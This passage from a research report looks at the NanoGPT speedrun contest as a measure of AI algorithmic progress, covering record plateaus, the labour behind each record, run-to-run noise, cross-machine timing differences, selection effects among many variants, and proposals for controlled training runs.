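The plateau in early 2025, when nobody set a record between 26 January and 24 May, nevertheless convinced some observers that progress had stalled. A commenter on the contestant's essay recalled the impression that the contest had "saturated" after its 15-fold improvement. The contestant, who worked outside AI and had studied language models for only six months, then came up with most of the next 20% improvement. The pause may therefore have happened more because few people were trying than because few ideas remained.

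Effort data would settle that question, and METR (2026) made a rough attempt to collect them in July. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records and had a language model estimate the hours behind each entry. Up to record 19, in January 2025, a 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour. After that it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours, with no clear trend as the record fell from three minutes to about a minute and a half. The marginal return therefore dropped once, by a factor of about twelve, and then held steady. METR doubts that the return would stay constant over a wider range, and the language model's estimates matched the contestants' own only weakly.

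The slowdown in spring 2026 is too short to interpret, since the contest had already gone four months without a record and then recovered. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an AI system has since cut the time to 77.5 seconds, from a human record of 79.7, closing 18% of the gap to the hardware limit. That implies a limit of about 67 seconds, a fifth of a doubling in speed from the new record. The limit probably applies only to the current algorithm, though, and a better one would lower it.

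### How precise are such contests?

djdumpling found that the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0014 across repeated runs of the same program. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 training steps raised the loss by 0.0038, so the noise in one run is equivalent to about 11 steps, or less than 1% of the training. This noise is less than a hundredth of the scatter assumed for published models. At this precision, the irregular arrival of new ideas limits detection of a slowdown more than measurement error does.

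The same program took about 82 seconds on the official machine and 86 on a rented one with the same type of chip, a gap larger than the improvement in most single records. The organisers therefore have each entrant run the old and new programs on the same machine and subtract the difference from the official record. Combining times from different machines in one series would create a false breakpoint.

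The other error comes from searching through many variants. If a contestant tries 650 and judges each by one run with 0.8% noise, the best will look about 2.5% better by luck alone. METR saw this when it had AI agents work on the contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when the runs were repeated. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. As AI systems set more of the records, organisers will need stricter confirmation to avoid recording lucky results as progress.

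A steady speedrun record would not rule out a slowdown in large models. Some of the speedrun's tricks work only at its model size, and the contest can't show the value of innovations that help only at larger scales. Other results do transfer to larger models. Developers of the large open models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, and an early version of the speedrun, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 on a standard test for $233, compared with $576 for the baseline.

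### What would shorten the wait

The most useful addition would be a yearly series of controlled training runs. Researchers would train the best current methods and a fixed set of old ones to the same losses, several times each, and publish the compute used. If this reduced the scatter to 0.1, testing five methods a year would reveal a halving in about a year and a half, or in one year if the date of the change were known. The runs should cover several target losses because the benefit of some innovations, such as the Transformer, grows with scale.

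This would be cheap at small scale. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), can now spend three hours and about $73 to train a model that outscores the largest GPT-2, which cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. At frontier scale, only the AI companies can supply the data. They know their own compute and methods, which removes two of the hazards above, and they already run related tests. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, OpenAI has used the NanoGPT speedrun to evaluate how well its models do research. If companies published how much compute last year's and this year's methods need to reach the same loss, at two or more budgets, outsiders could follow the rate of progress without learning the methods.

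### Scores

The speedrun's score depends on the baseline. Its halving time had already lengthened to 4.6 months between mid-December 2024 and late January 2025, so the signal became detectable just as the plateau began.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speed, against its first eight months | 2 months | Almost no growth for six months, then about 9 months | January 2025 | Yes, from January 2025 | Hit | About zero |
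| NanoGPT speed, against the trend since 2019 | about 17 months | Almost no growth for six months, then about 9 months | May 2025 | No | False alarm | – |
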